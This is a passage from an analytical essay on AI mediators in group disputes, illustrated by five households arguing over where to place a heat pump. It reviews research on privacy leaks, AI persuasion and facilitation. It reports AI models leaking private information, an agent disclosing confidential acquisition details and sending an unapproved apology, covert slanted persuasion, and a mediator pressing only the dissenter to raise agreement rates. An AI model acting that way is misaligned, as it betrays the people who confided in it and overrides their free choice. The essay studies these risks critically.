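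The general model's confidence was also poorly calibrated. Cui and Lin sampled its answer five times and treated the share of votes for each ranking as its confidence. These probabilities were less accurate than giving all six rankings equal odds. Five samples give only a rough estimate, and today's strongest models may do better, but the result is a good reason for a mediator to check a guess before acting on it. It could write, "I have the impression that quiet mornings matter more to you than the cost. Is that right?" The household could correct a wrong guess in seconds.

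In *SoCRATES*, Yun, Park and colleagues (2026) built 40 disputes from real public conflicts and had language models play the parties. The mediator saw the background and the conversation, and had to infer each party's priorities and starting stance. The best of the eight models tested as mediator closed about a third of the gap between what the parties agreed on unaided and full consensus. This may be better than it sounds, because the researchers kept only disputes that had ended in deadlock three times without a mediator. However, the score measures agreement, so it doesn't show whether a mediator misread the parties or handled them badly.

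A model can also identify what someone wants but fail to use that information. In the simulated bargaining of *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), informed models' estimates of the other side's preferences were more than about 70% accurate by the midpoint, but the final price followed the first offer much more closely than what the parties valued. A mediator with this weakness might learn that the fifth household needs quiet mornings and still draft a compromise around whichever site was suggested first.

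Even if a mediator understands a participant's priorities accurately, that understanding can go out of date. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, participants ranked their priorities before a dispute and again after it. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean that the order stayed the same. Some of the difference may come from careless answers, but a mediator that recorded everyone's priorities at the start should ask again before it drafts an agreement.

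Emotions offer another clue, since anger and fear can lead to the same refusal. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rate emotions in 2,025 text disputes between buyers and sellers. GPT-4o's anger ratings correlated at 0.54 with the frustration that participants reported, and its fear ratings at 0.36. For an older model, the correlations were 0.29 and 0.03. But participants reported only frustration, so the study can't establish whether GPT-4o recognised fear itself.

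Having an expert check the model's reading may not be enough. In *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), experts compared a model's label for a writer's emotion with the writer's own label. They chose the model's label 44% of the time and the writer's 40%. A human mediator could easily approve a plausible account of the fifth household's feelings that the household would reject.

### How a model can misread a dissenter

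A household that writes awkwardly may get worse help. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, gave 34 open-weight models writing requests with the same intent but different levels of English. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but weak organisation or vocabulary in a request tended to reappear in the response. A one-point drop on a four-point measure of fluency lowered answer quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. The effect is small and these weren't mediation tasks, but a model that summarises five households' views could still make the least fluent one seem to have the weakest case.

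Models can misjudge tone much more badly. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested emotion models on tweets in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and General American English. African American speakers of AAVE judged which of the AAVE tweets expressed anger. The models wrongly detected anger in AAVE tweets more than twice as often as in General American English ones. The false alarm rate of SpanEmo, a popular emotion model, rose from 25% to 60%. Only three people judged the AAVE tweets, but the gap is large. Emotional expression also varies by culture, as *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) found among disputants from more than 75 countries.

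Designers sometimes build such misreadings into a system. *MIND* (2026), a group travel planner, instructs a model to guess how much someone cares from how strongly they word a request. "Must" or "essential" suggests a priority of 9 or 10 out of 10, and "prefer" suggests 1 to 4. A night worker who politely writes "we would prefer another site" would then score lower than a neighbour who calls the savings essential.

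A system can also be too trusting. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) assumes that people's statements about their preferences are broadly truthful, which a holdout could exploit. The researchers suggest giving less weight to statements that don't fit a person's offers or earlier remarks. That might catch some bluffs, but it could also penalise someone who explains themselves badly or has changed their mind.

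None of these tests checked whether a model could tell a real hardship from a bluff when both were described in the same words. The mediators in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* had instructions to consider intervening over "unreasonable demands", and a demand for the roof could look unreasonable to a mediator that doesn't know about the night shifts. Persistence is poor evidence of bad faith, because a person who would lose sleep has as much reason to keep refusing as one who wants money.

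Dismissing a real harm is also worse than believing a bluff, because one household would lose sleep for as long as the machine lasts, whereas the other four would overpay. The mediator should therefore take a claimed harm seriously unless it has specific evidence against it, and look for facts that anyone can check, such as the noise level at the bedroom window. It should check the other four's estimate of the savings just as carefully.

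Fear is probably the hardest cause for a program to detect. A text chat doesn't reveal who is sitting beside the person typing, or who will read the conversation later. AFCC bars mediators from taking family cases without specific training in recognising domestic abuse, and a program with no comparable record of recognising abuse shouldn't screen for it alone. The program could ask each household whether they feel free to say no, and pass any worrying answer to a trained human.

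### Keeping private answers private

People will explain their real reasons only if they trust the mediator to keep them private. Kim writes in *What privacy leads must ask before allowing generative AI* that dispute resolution relies on private sessions staying confidential. Using an unvetted AI tool may let a third party keep what people type and, in a legal dispute, may accidentally waive attorney-client privilege. AFCC requires mediators to discuss confidentiality before any separate session. With an AI mediator, that discussion should cover who can read the chat, including any human supervisor, and how long the company keeps it.

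The model itself may also reveal private information. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 562 simulated workplace group chats, where the model was the assistant to one employee. It had notes about that employee, including sensitive facts such as a health condition, and had to answer a colleague's question in front of everyone. GPT-5.5 leaked private information in 49% of the chats and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39%. A strict privacy instruction cut both figures to about 9%, but GPT-5.5's share of useful answers fell from 82% to 66%.

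In a separate comparison, GPT-5.5 leaked information in 27% of group chats even though the notes specified whom to keep it from. That was about twice its rate in one-to-one conversations. An AI mediator's job is even harder than these assistants' because it holds private information from every household.

*Got a Secret?* (2026) found that AI agents were more likely to share private details after seeing others disclose theirs. So if one household tells the group about its debts, a model might become more likely to reveal another's medical history. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a real case from 2025 in which a startup's agent disclosed confidential information about a possible acquisition to an outsider, then sent an apology that nobody had approved.

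In a group of five, a mediator can give away a secret without stating it. If it says "One household is worried about noise in the mornings," the others will know it means the household with the bedroom above the machine. If it proposes switching the machine off from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m., they will know that somebody sleeps then.

A mediator can also keep a secret and still use it against the person who shared it. For example, the fifth household might say privately that it would accept insulation if it had to, and the mediator might then stop mentioning the roof. Yang and Nyarko call their program an "information fiduciary", a third party that may neither disclose nor use private information to the detriment of the person who shared it. Dropping the roof because of what the household said would break the duty not to use the information against it.

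As a safeguard, the mediator can end each private session by asking what it may pass on and what it may use without revealing. The model that writes to the group would then receive only the points the household had approved. It couldn't leak the transcript because it wouldn't have it, but it might also miss a good compromise because it would have less information than Yang and Nyarko's program, which used both sides' full interviews to write its proposals.

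The second household, which agreed in public and objected in private, may refuse to let the mediator pass on anything. The mediator would then know that the plan the group was about to adopt had less support than it seemed to, but couldn't tell them. It could still propose a secret ballot of all five households before they commit.

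## Challenging a participant: questions, advice and pressure

Once the mediator knows why the fifth household objects, it may have good reason to challenge the objection. Never challenging anyone can be risky, since Bergen and Kraus's program may have hardened people's positions by affirming them so often. But a challenge can also wear down someone who was right to refuse, so it matters how hard the mediator pushes and whether it pushes the other households too.

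### From asking to pressing

A mediator can challenge someone in at least five ways. In order of how far they intrude on the person's decision, it can:

1. **Ask:** "Have you heard this model running?"
2. **Inform:** "Those noise figures are for the older model. Here are the new ones."
3. **Predict what happens without an agreement:** "If the building votes, proposal A will probably pass."
4. **Recommend:** "I think you should accept the insulation."
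5. **Press:** "The others agreed an hour ago. Do you really want to hold them up?"

The last example is phrased as a question, so an operator can't keep a program gentle just by telling it to ask questions. A better guide is what happens to the household if it says no. It can ignore a question about noise without consequence, but if it refuses under pressure, it may face four annoyed neighbours or have to sit through the same argument again.

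Mediators usually discuss this with two labels, facilitative and evaluative. The labels come from Riskin's *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques* (1996), which proposed a grid for classifying mediators, partly to help people choose one. A facilitative mediator helps the parties talk and find their own solution, mostly by asking questions and giving information. An evaluative mediator also assesses each side's case, predicts how a court would rule and may recommend terms. A reply, *Mapping Mediation* (1998), accepted that many mediators evaluate and that mixing the two approaches can be useful, but argued that nobody should call a neutral's evaluation "mediation". Riskin later criticised the framework too, according to Wolters Kluwer's *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual Framework*, yet many mediators and trainers still use it and feel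 strongly about which kind of mediation is good.

The labels "facilitative" and "evaluative" are too coarse for instructing an AI mediator. "Evaluative" covers both predicting and recommending, and neither has to involve pressure, though some people assume they do. A mediator can predict a court's ruling once and then drop the subject. Telling a model to "be facilitative" doesn't rule out pressure, because the model could still ask the same question until a participant gives up.

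### When a challenge is paternalistic

"Paternalistic" is a common complaint about mediators who push, and it has a fairly exact meaning. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggests that one person acts paternalistically towards another, by doing or omitting something, when three conditions hold:

1. The act or omission interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
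2. The other person has not consented to it.
3. The first person does it only because they believe it will improve the other's welfare or otherwise promote their good.

Soft and hard paternalists disagree about when paternalism is justified. In John Stuart Mill's example, a person who can't understand a warning is about to cross a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would hold them back long enough to find out whether they know about the damage, then let them cross if they still want to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop them even if they know. In Joel Feinberg's version of soft paternalism, others may inform someone or point out faults in their reasoning when their choice is not fully voluntary, but must respect the choice once it is. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) likewise makes soft paternalism depend on whether the person chose "in a substantially voluntary way".

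Dworkin also distinguishes interfering with people's means from interfering with their ends. A weak paternalist might stop a household that wants quiet from choosing the noisier site by mistake, but only a strong paternalist would overrule it for caring too much about quiet.

These definitions give different answers for three things a mediator might do.

**Correcting a false belief about noise.** If the fifth household has read the figures for an older machine, pointing this out isn't paternalistic, because accurate information leaves the household free to refuse. AFCC lets mediators give information they are qualified to provide, though not legal advice. An AI mediator would do better to show the manufacturer's data than to quote a noise level from memory, because the household could then check it. The mediator would be going further if it refused to record the household's objection until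 someone there had gone to hear the machine. A soft paternalist could defend even this as making sure the household knew what it was refusing, provided that the objection stood after the visit.

**Saying that an offer is good for the household.** "The insulation is a good deal for you" is advice, and the household can ignore it. Such advice usually doesn't meet Dworkin's first condition, so it usually isn't paternalistic. The mediator can still be wrong to give it, because the household may think the mediator is its own adviser, when the mediator owes the same duty to the other four.

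**Withholding an option to prevent a bad choice.** Suppose the fifth household has little money, and the mediator leaves the roof off the list of proposals to keep the household from choosing it and going into debt. This meets all three conditions for paternalism. Dworkin counts withholding information that someone has a right to have as a clear case of interference, the household can't consent to an omission it doesn't know about, and the mediator is acting only for the household's good. Soft paternalism doesn't justify the omission, because the mediator could explain what the roof would cost. A hard paternalist might approve, but would have to accept a program deciding what a competent adult can afford.

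The mediator has to list the proposals in some order, and the order may affect what people choose. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein would call this a nudge, which predictably changes behaviour without removing an option or significantly changing the economic incentives. They point out that someone has to arrange the choices somehow, but the mediator can shuffle the list for each household instead of picking the order it thinks best.

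### Pressing someone for the group's benefit

An AI mediator is more likely to press the fifth household for the benefit of the other four than for that household's own benefit. Four of the five households it is trying to satisfy want the cheap site, and the mediator gets an agreement when the fifth gives way.

If the mediator hid the roof to save the other four households money, the act wouldn't be paternalistic, because it wouldn't meet Dworkin's third condition. But it would be harder to defend than paternalism. A paternalist at least intends to benefit the person they interfere with, whereas here the fifth household would lose sleep and its neighbours would get most of the saving. The mediator couldn't appeal to soft paternalism either, since it wouldn't be trying to make the household's choice better informed.

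The two are easy to confuse because a mediator can use the same words for both. "It would be better for you to settle this today" might express real concern about the household's legal bills, or it might be a way to finish the job. Motives can also be mixed, and Dworkin leaves open whether acting "only" for the person's good is too strict a condition. When the mediator is a program, it may be impossible to say what the motive was. The households would learn more by checking who gains if the fifth household gives way, and whether the mediator has ever told any of the other four that it would be better off giving way.

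A mediator can still tell the fifth household how its refusal affects other people. If the second household can't afford its share of the roof and agrees to disclose this, the mediator should tell the fifth. But the mediator should present it as the second household's problem, not as advice about what is good for the fifth.

### Predicting an outcome and recommending a deal

The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 518*, issued on 15 October 2025, gives lawyers who mediate guidance on the difference between predicting and recommending. It starts from the duty to explain the mediator's role. A lawyer-mediator must tell parties without a lawyer that the mediator does not represent them. If they seem to misunderstand, the mediator must explain how a neutral differs from a lawyer acting for a client.

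After that, the mediator must not go back to sounding like the party's lawyer. The mediator may give an opinion on how a tribunal is likely to rule, and may provide truthful information that makes it "obvious" to a party whether a settlement serves their interests. But the mediator should not say that the settlement is in the party's best interest, even because the party would probably lose in court. The party might rely on this as they would on their own lawyer's advice. If a party asks for legal advice, the mediator should explain the mediator's role again and suggest finding a lawyer.

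In the building dispute, a lawyer-mediator could tell the fifth household, "I think a court would probably let the machine stay." The mediator should not add "so the insulation is your best option", because that recommends a choice.

Waldman (2026), in *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518*, doubts that the distinction between legal information and legal advice matters much. In one of her examples, a mediator may predict that a court would award between $250,000 and $500,000, but may not add that accepting $400,000 is therefore in the party's best interest. She asks whether the distinction is merely a formality if the mediator can supply enough information to make the conclusion obvious.

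Waldman also shows that much of what mediation rules once treated as advice now counts as information. In 2000, Virginia's guidance barred mediators from applying the law to the facts to predict the outcome of a legal issue. In 1999, North Carolina's courts told mediators never to express an opinion on a proposal, but the state's current standards let them do so as a last resort if a party asks. California and Florida let mediators discuss how the law applies or what might happen in court.

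Waldman also objects that the opinion describes the mediator's job as helping to resolve the dispute regardless of where a party's interest lies. She had always thought her job was to help both parties reach something better than leaving the decision to a court, and she isn't sure what value mediators offer if they give that up.

She is right that most of the persuasion comes from the prediction. But the distinction between predicting and recommending still has some meaning, because a recommendation includes a judgement that a prediction leaves out. The fifth household could ask a lawyer to check the claim that it would lose in court, but the household itself would have to decide how much money a quiet morning is worth and whether it would rather lose than agree. A mediator who adds "so accept" has answered those questions for the household.

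The opinion has a limited reach. According to JAMS's *Truth, Confidentiality and the Case for Mediation*, it was the American Bar Association's first to apply the rules of professional conduct directly to lawyers serving as mediators. It is persuasive guidance, not binding law. The American Arbitration Association's *How to Avoid Common Ethical Mistakes as a Neutral or an Advocate* notes that it does not apply to mediators who aren't lawyers, so it doesn't cover a program acting alone. The mediator Greenspan (2026) thinks it doesn't stop a mediator from proposing a settlement. Sending a proposal to everyone does seem different from telling one party that it should accept.

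Under AFCC's standards for family mediators, a mediator "shall never pressure parties into settlement". The mediator must also tell the parties that they may refuse any proposal, including the mediator's own, and should offer them time to reflect before they sign. The standards don't define pressure, so an AI mediator's operator would have to. A sensible definition would include repeating a request after a clear refusal, inventing a deadline, and telling a household that it alone is holding things up.

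### Honesty between separate rooms

A mediator who carries messages can also push someone by slightly misrepresenting what the other side will accept. American ethics rules allow a lawyer negotiating for a client to exaggerate somewhat, for example by understating the client's willingness to compromise, because everyone expects this from negotiators and discounts what they say. In Formal Opinion 518, the American Bar Association denies lawyer-mediators the same freedom because parties have no reason to be on guard against a neutral mediator.

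Suppose the four households offer insulation and call it their final offer, but privately tell the mediator that they would pay for the roof if they had to. A lawyer-mediator couldn't then tell the fifth household, "This is the best offer you will get." The mediator could report that the four call the offer final, making clear that this is their claim, but couldn't suggest that it was believable. A lawyer-mediator must also describe each side's position without any "inappropriate gloss", which would be hard for a program that rewords everyone's messages to follow.

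The fifth household might then ask whether the offer is final. If the mediator normally confirms true claims and declines to comment on false ones, its silence will reveal that the offer is not final. The mediator would need to give the same answer every time, perhaps "I never comment on whether an offer is final", and to explain this policy before the talks begin.

Waldman raises a harder case, in which a party asks the mediator to present the party's idea as the mediator's own because people tend to dismiss ideas that come from the other side. She suggests saying that the idea "emerged" in a discussion with the other side. If someone asks outright whose idea it was, she thinks the mediator might reply that it seems like a good idea and ask whether it matters. This only just avoids a direct lie. A program that drafts its own proposals as well as passing on other people's could mislead the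 household without saying anything false, because they would naturally assume that an unattributed idea was the program's.

### How persuasive a model can be

Formal Opinion 518 lets mediators give as much truthful information as they like. That may be reasonable for a human mediator, but giving information is also what makes language models so persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics, researched them for about eight paid hours and could win bonuses. They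 moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. The AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still finished 4.1 points behind. The gap disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' own length and pace, which were 50 words per message and a minute and a half per reply. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words at a time, almost instantly.

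The likely reason is the drop in factual claims, from about 37 per conversation to about 12 under the limit. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing false claims. Requiring a mediator to be truthful would therefore help, but a household could still give way because it had received more facts than it could answer.

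In the last experiment, 18 professional fundraisers competed with an AI to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, so the AI's advantage extends to what people do with small amounts of money.

These models had instructions to persuade, which a mediator shouldn't have, and the topics were public policies. The fifth household would be defending its own bedroom, and it knows far more about its own sleep than most people know about a policy. The AI's lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). The results still suggest that, as a precaution, a mediator should keep its messages short when it challenges someone. Short messages would also give the household time to think of a reply.

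Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is less comforting in a mediation than in a survey, because a signed agreement remains in force after the effect fades. The fifth household could change its mind about proposal A by spring and still have the machine under the window. AFCC's time to reflect is a good safeguard, but nobody measured how much of the effect wears off in the first few days.

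Some models are also more persuasive than others. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. A challenge may leave someone unsure without convincing them of anything. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with an AI lowered people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that such conversations could raise it. If that holds in mediation, an AI mediator that shook the fifth household's confidence might not be able to restore it with some encouragement.

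### Open and hidden persuasion

If a mediator openly recommends proposal A, the fifth household can at least argue against the recommendation. A mediator might instead favour proposal A through what it mentions and how it answers questions, without ever recommending it.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared hidden and open persuasion about a universal basic income. They built a chatbot, which 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota used for four weeks before the test began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot slipped in arguments against the person's view whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them finished with a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

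Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. Measured as support for paying everyone $1,500 a month, the shift was about 1 percentage point for hidden persuasion, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and about 21 points for the open conversation.

This is reassuring about ordinary chatbots but less so about mediators. Hidden persuasion failed partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. The topic came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and four in ten people never encountered it, even after the researchers added prompts about the economy. A mediator would have many more chances, because everyone in the mediation is already talking about the heat pump. The chatbot's asides were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with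 212 when the persuasion was open. That may explain why even people who received its arguments changed their views little.

A smaller test in the same project comes closer to mediation. The researchers paid participants to talk with the chatbot about social media, which it was told either to present favourably or to assess by weighing the pros and cons. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The effect was about half that of the open conversation on basic income, though the topics differ. This suggests that a slanted mediator could have a real effect on parties who are discussing the subject of its slant.

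People partly noticed the hidden arguments. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's text, where an outside auditor could find it. In a mediation, the auditor would need to see all five households' private chats, because the fifth household can't compare its own with its neighbours'.

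### Challenging only those who disagree

A mediator could treat the fifth household unfairly even if every question it asked was fair. It would only have to ask nobody else.

*Unleashing the transformative power of deliberation with contextual citizens* (Lambert-Mogliansky and Frérot, 2025) shows mathematically why a facilitator might do this. In the model, people can look at an issue through only one "thinking frame" at a time, such as cost or quiet. Trying out another person's frame can change someone's opinion even if they learn no new facts. The researchers borrow the mathematics from quantum mechanics but don't suggest that brains work by quantum physics.

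Suppose Alice supports a proposal and Bob opposes it. Let *x* be the chance that a supporter in one frame is still a supporter after switching to the other, with the same chance for opponents. The facilitator asks Bob to consider the proposal in Alice's frame and then return to his own. He can end up as a supporter in two ways:

- He switches to support in Alice's frame, with probability 1 − *x*, and keeps that view when he returns, with probability *x*.
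- He stays opposed in Alice's frame, with probability *x*, and switches on the way back, with probability 1 − *x*.

Adding the two gives a total chance of 2*x*(1 − *x*). This is zero if the two frames always give matching answers, and it peaks at one half when *x* is one half, where an opinion in one frame doesn't help predict the opinion in the other. If Bob doesn't change his mind, Alice tries his frame, which brings the chance of agreement after two rounds to three quarters. The order matters because the pair has a 50% chance of settling on Alice's view and only 25% on Bob's. The researchers would therefore draw lots for who speaks first.

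By the same formula, if Alice and Bob both support the proposal, asking Bob to reconsider it has the same chance of turning him against it. A facilitator who wants as much support as possible should therefore ask only those who disagree with the intended result to reconsider. Lambert-Mogliansky and Frérot use "benevolent" to describe a facilitator with this aim. They admit that this unequal treatment is unfortunate from a democratic point of view, and suggest that separate working groups might make it less controversial.

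The strategy can work against the majority. In the paper's example, 80 people support a proposal and 75 oppose it, and each person asked to reconsider has a 50% chance of switching sides. The largest group that shares both a frame and an opinion is 60 of the supporters. Asking them to reconsider should raise the opposition to 105. The best option for the original majority is to ask a group of 40 opponents, which should raise support to only 100. The facilitator therefore asks the 60 supporters, trying to overturn the majority.

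With five households, the majority has no such worry. Suppose four think about cost, the fifth thinks about quiet, and anyone who reconsiders has a 50% chance of switching. Questioning only the fifth gives proposal A an expected 4.5 supporters. Questioning the other four to build opposition gives an expected three opponents. The facilitator should therefore keep questioning the fifth, with a new frame each time. After three rounds, the fifth household has only a one in eight chance of still objecting, although it has learned nothing new about the machine.

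The model is highly simplified. It assumes that people do as the facilitator asks, and that the facilitator knows how every frame relates to every other. Real people also tire of repeated questions or become more stubborn. The researchers were still planning an experiment to test their procedure. But even without the quantum mathematics, the incentive arises whenever reconsidering can change minds in both directions and someone scores the mediator on how many people agree. A company that trained its AI model on agreement rates could produce this behaviour unintentionally.

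Asking everyone the same question would remove the one-sidedness. The fifth household would think about what the roof costs its neighbours, and the other four would imagine sleeping above the machine. Under the same assumptions, expected support for proposal A would be 2.5 households instead of 4.5. The mediator would then have a much weaker case for telling the fifth household that it was the only one standing in the way.

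## Making sure a dissenter is heard

Asking every household the same question only helps if they answer honestly, and people who disagree with a group often pretend to agree, which psychologists call compliance. The second household is already doing this by supporting proposal A at the meeting while hating it in private.

### Why dissenters go quiet

In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people took turns calling out which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one were working for Asch, and on some rounds his helpers all gave the same wrong answer. The real participant went along with them in about a third of those rounds, although the right answer was obvious and nobody had made any threats. Dissenters who depend on the rest of their group have more to lose by disagreeing than Asch's participants did.

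In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth explains that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, so one person who challenges it frees others to speak, even if the challenger is wrong. If the fifth household goes quiet, the second household will probably never speak.

The group can also lose when a dissenter goes unheard. Researchers often study this loss with a "hidden profile", a task that divides the facts among the members so that each person's share favours an inferior option. The group can identify the best option only by pooling what its members know. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues found that groups hardly ever found the best option if everyone had favoured the same inferior one beforehand. Groups that began with a disagreement did significantly better, even if no member had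 favoured the best option, mainly because they discussed the choice more intensely. The fifth household could therefore be wrong about the noise and still help its neighbours, for example by getting them to read the installer's quote properly.

### Real dissent and devil's advocates

A group that wants these benefits without the quarrel might ask someone to play devil's advocate. Nemeth and her colleagues at Berkeley tested whether this works as well as real disagreement. She describes two of their experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

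In one experiment, groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much to pay an injured person. All the participants wanted to pay less than $150,000. The messages they saw from the others were scripted, and in some groups one member argued for a much larger sum. Some participants believed this was her real opinion, while others believed the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Her arguments were identical in both cases. Afterwards, participants who thought the dissent was real listed thoughts on both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly listed reasons supporting their original view.

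*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared real dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group knew that the advocate privately agreed with her assigned argument, knew that she disagreed with it, or didn't know what she thought. In every condition, an accomplice typed the same script during eight rounds of discussion about a management problem, and participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Only real dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones. Even an advocate known to agree with her argument did no better than the other advocates. Nemeth suspects that people engage less with someone playing a part because they can't hope to change that person's mind.

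An assigned critic may still be useful to a group that already disagrees. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) studied three-person groups that repeatedly divided money between two alternatives. The groups were less inclined to keep backing a losing choice if their members had disagreed at the start and one of them also played devil's advocate. These groups are closer to the heat pump dispute, where the fifth household really does object. A program that argues the household's case might support it, but would be a poor substitute if the household stopped coming to meetings.

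### How the decision rule changes who speaks

A group's decision rule also affects who talks. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) asked 94 groups of five people to decide how to redistribute the money they would earn in a later task. They randomly varied the number of women in each group and whether it had to decide by majority or unanimously. They recorded each person on a separate audio track and calculated their share of the talking time, which would be 20% if everyone talked equally.

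A woman in a group with four men spoke for 13.0% of the discussion under majority rule and 17.9% under unanimity. In an average discussion of about 25 minutes, that is roughly three and a quarter minutes compared with four and a half. A man in a group with four women also spoke for more of the discussion under unanimity, 28.9% compared with 18.3%. Unanimity therefore seems to help whoever is outnumbered, though in the man's case it made the discussion less equal.

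Karpowitz and colleagues think unanimity has this effect because a group that needs every vote can't ignore anyone. People who spoke for longer were also more likely to be named the most influential member. *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, by Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, found that outnumbered women under majority rule received more negative interruptions than positive ones, and that both they and others then saw them as less influential. Under unanimity, positive interruptions outnumbered negative ones.

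These people were outnumbered by gender, and many of them may have agreed with the rest of the group, so the evidence about lone dissenters is indirect. It also comes from only six to ten groups of each kind. Unanimity can also hurt dissenters, because a group that needs their vote may press them harder for it at the end. A mediator can't change the building's rule, but it can suggest that the households look for a plan all five can accept before anyone calls a vote. That might get the fifth household some of the attention that a veto would.

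### Inviting quiet members to speak

The simplest thing a mediator can do during the discussion is notice who hasn't spoken and ask them to. Software is good at this because it can count everyone's contributions while following the argument.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) tested such a program on 1,475 people in 281 groups. Each group had ten minutes of text chat to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Thirty facts about the cities were divided among the members as a hidden profile, so that each person's own facts favoured the wrong city. Some groups had no facilitator, some saw a single message encouraging them to share what they knew, some had a human facilitator, and some had GPT-4o as facilitator. The human facilitators were ordinary participants, not professionals. Both kinds of facilitator were told to make sure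 everyone was heard and to keep track of the pros and cons.

GPT-4o addressed a member directly in 68% of its messages, typically to point out that they hadn't contributed yet, whereas the human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs. Almost a quarter of the humans never did. GPT-4o was also long-winded, averaging 79 words per message to the humans' nine.

Groups with the AI facilitator brought up 2.9 more facts than groups without a facilitator and 2.5 more than groups with a human one. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the AI-facilitated groups, compared with 47% with a human facilitator and 39% with none. The most talkative members didn't contribute more facts than before, so the gain seems to have come from people who would otherwise have added nothing.

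But the groups didn't choose better. Groups facilitated by GPT-4o picked the best city 23% of the time, compared with 30% for groups with a human facilitator and 31% for groups with none. These differences could easily be due to chance. Facts about the city that had looked best at the start were more strongly linked to the final choice than facts about the other cities. Likewise, the fifth household could explain its night shifts in full to four people who had already settled on the cheap site without changing their minds.

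Being called on also made some people uncomfortable. One participant felt "a bit pressured" and singled out, even though they were only being asked for facts about a city, in a task where everyone wanted the same thing. If a mediator asks the second household in front of everyone what it thinks of proposal A, the household must either start an argument with its neighbours or repeat that it's happy with the plan, and saying so again will make it harder to object later.

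Alsobay and colleagues suggest that a facilitator could also contact people individually. In the building, the mediator could first ask each household privately whether it has a point to raise and whether it wants to raise the point itself. The mediator could then ask the whole group a question that gives a household with a point a chance to raise it, such as "What would each of you change about proposal A?" A household that still prefers to say nothing should be able to pass without explaining why.

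### Taking turns, as in a restorative circle

In a restorative circle, people sit in a ring and pass around an object called a talking piece. Whoever holds it may speak while everyone else listens, and anyone may pass it on without speaking. The facilitator usually opens with a question for everyone, then sends the piece around again so people can respond to what they have heard. A mediator can do the same online with a speaking queue.

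Speaking in turn protects a dissenter from interruptions and from having to fight for a chance to speak. It doesn't remove the pressure to conform, which Asch's participants felt even though they spoke in turn. If three households praise the cheap site before the second household's turn, it will hear a growing consensus and may decide that this isn't the moment to object. A mediator can avoid this by having all five households write down their answers before the round begins, then showing the answers at the same time. It should also change who goes first from one round to the next.

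A fixed time limit can also put a dissenter at a disadvantage. The 45-second turns on Stanford's platform are long enough to say "I agree, it's the cheapest," but someone who has to explain shift work, sleep and why earplugs don't help may need longer. The households could let anyone ask for a second turn before the others reply.

### Counterarguments from the AI

An AI can also raise objections to the majority's plan so that a person doesn't have to. This would have some value even when the objections are only an exercise. Popular Science's *Does playing devil’s advocate do more harm than good?* describes a 2014 study in which people assigned to give others negative feedback felt a threat to their own sense of belonging.

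Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested this in South Korea with 96 people in 24 groups of four. They randomly assigned three people in each group to be "seniors" and one to be a "junior". They chose three seniors because earlier research suggested that pressure to conform grows until the majority reaches about three and then levels off. The seniors' instructions favoured safe choices and the junior's favoured bold ones. The junior also believed that the seniors' evaluation would affect the junior's own pay.

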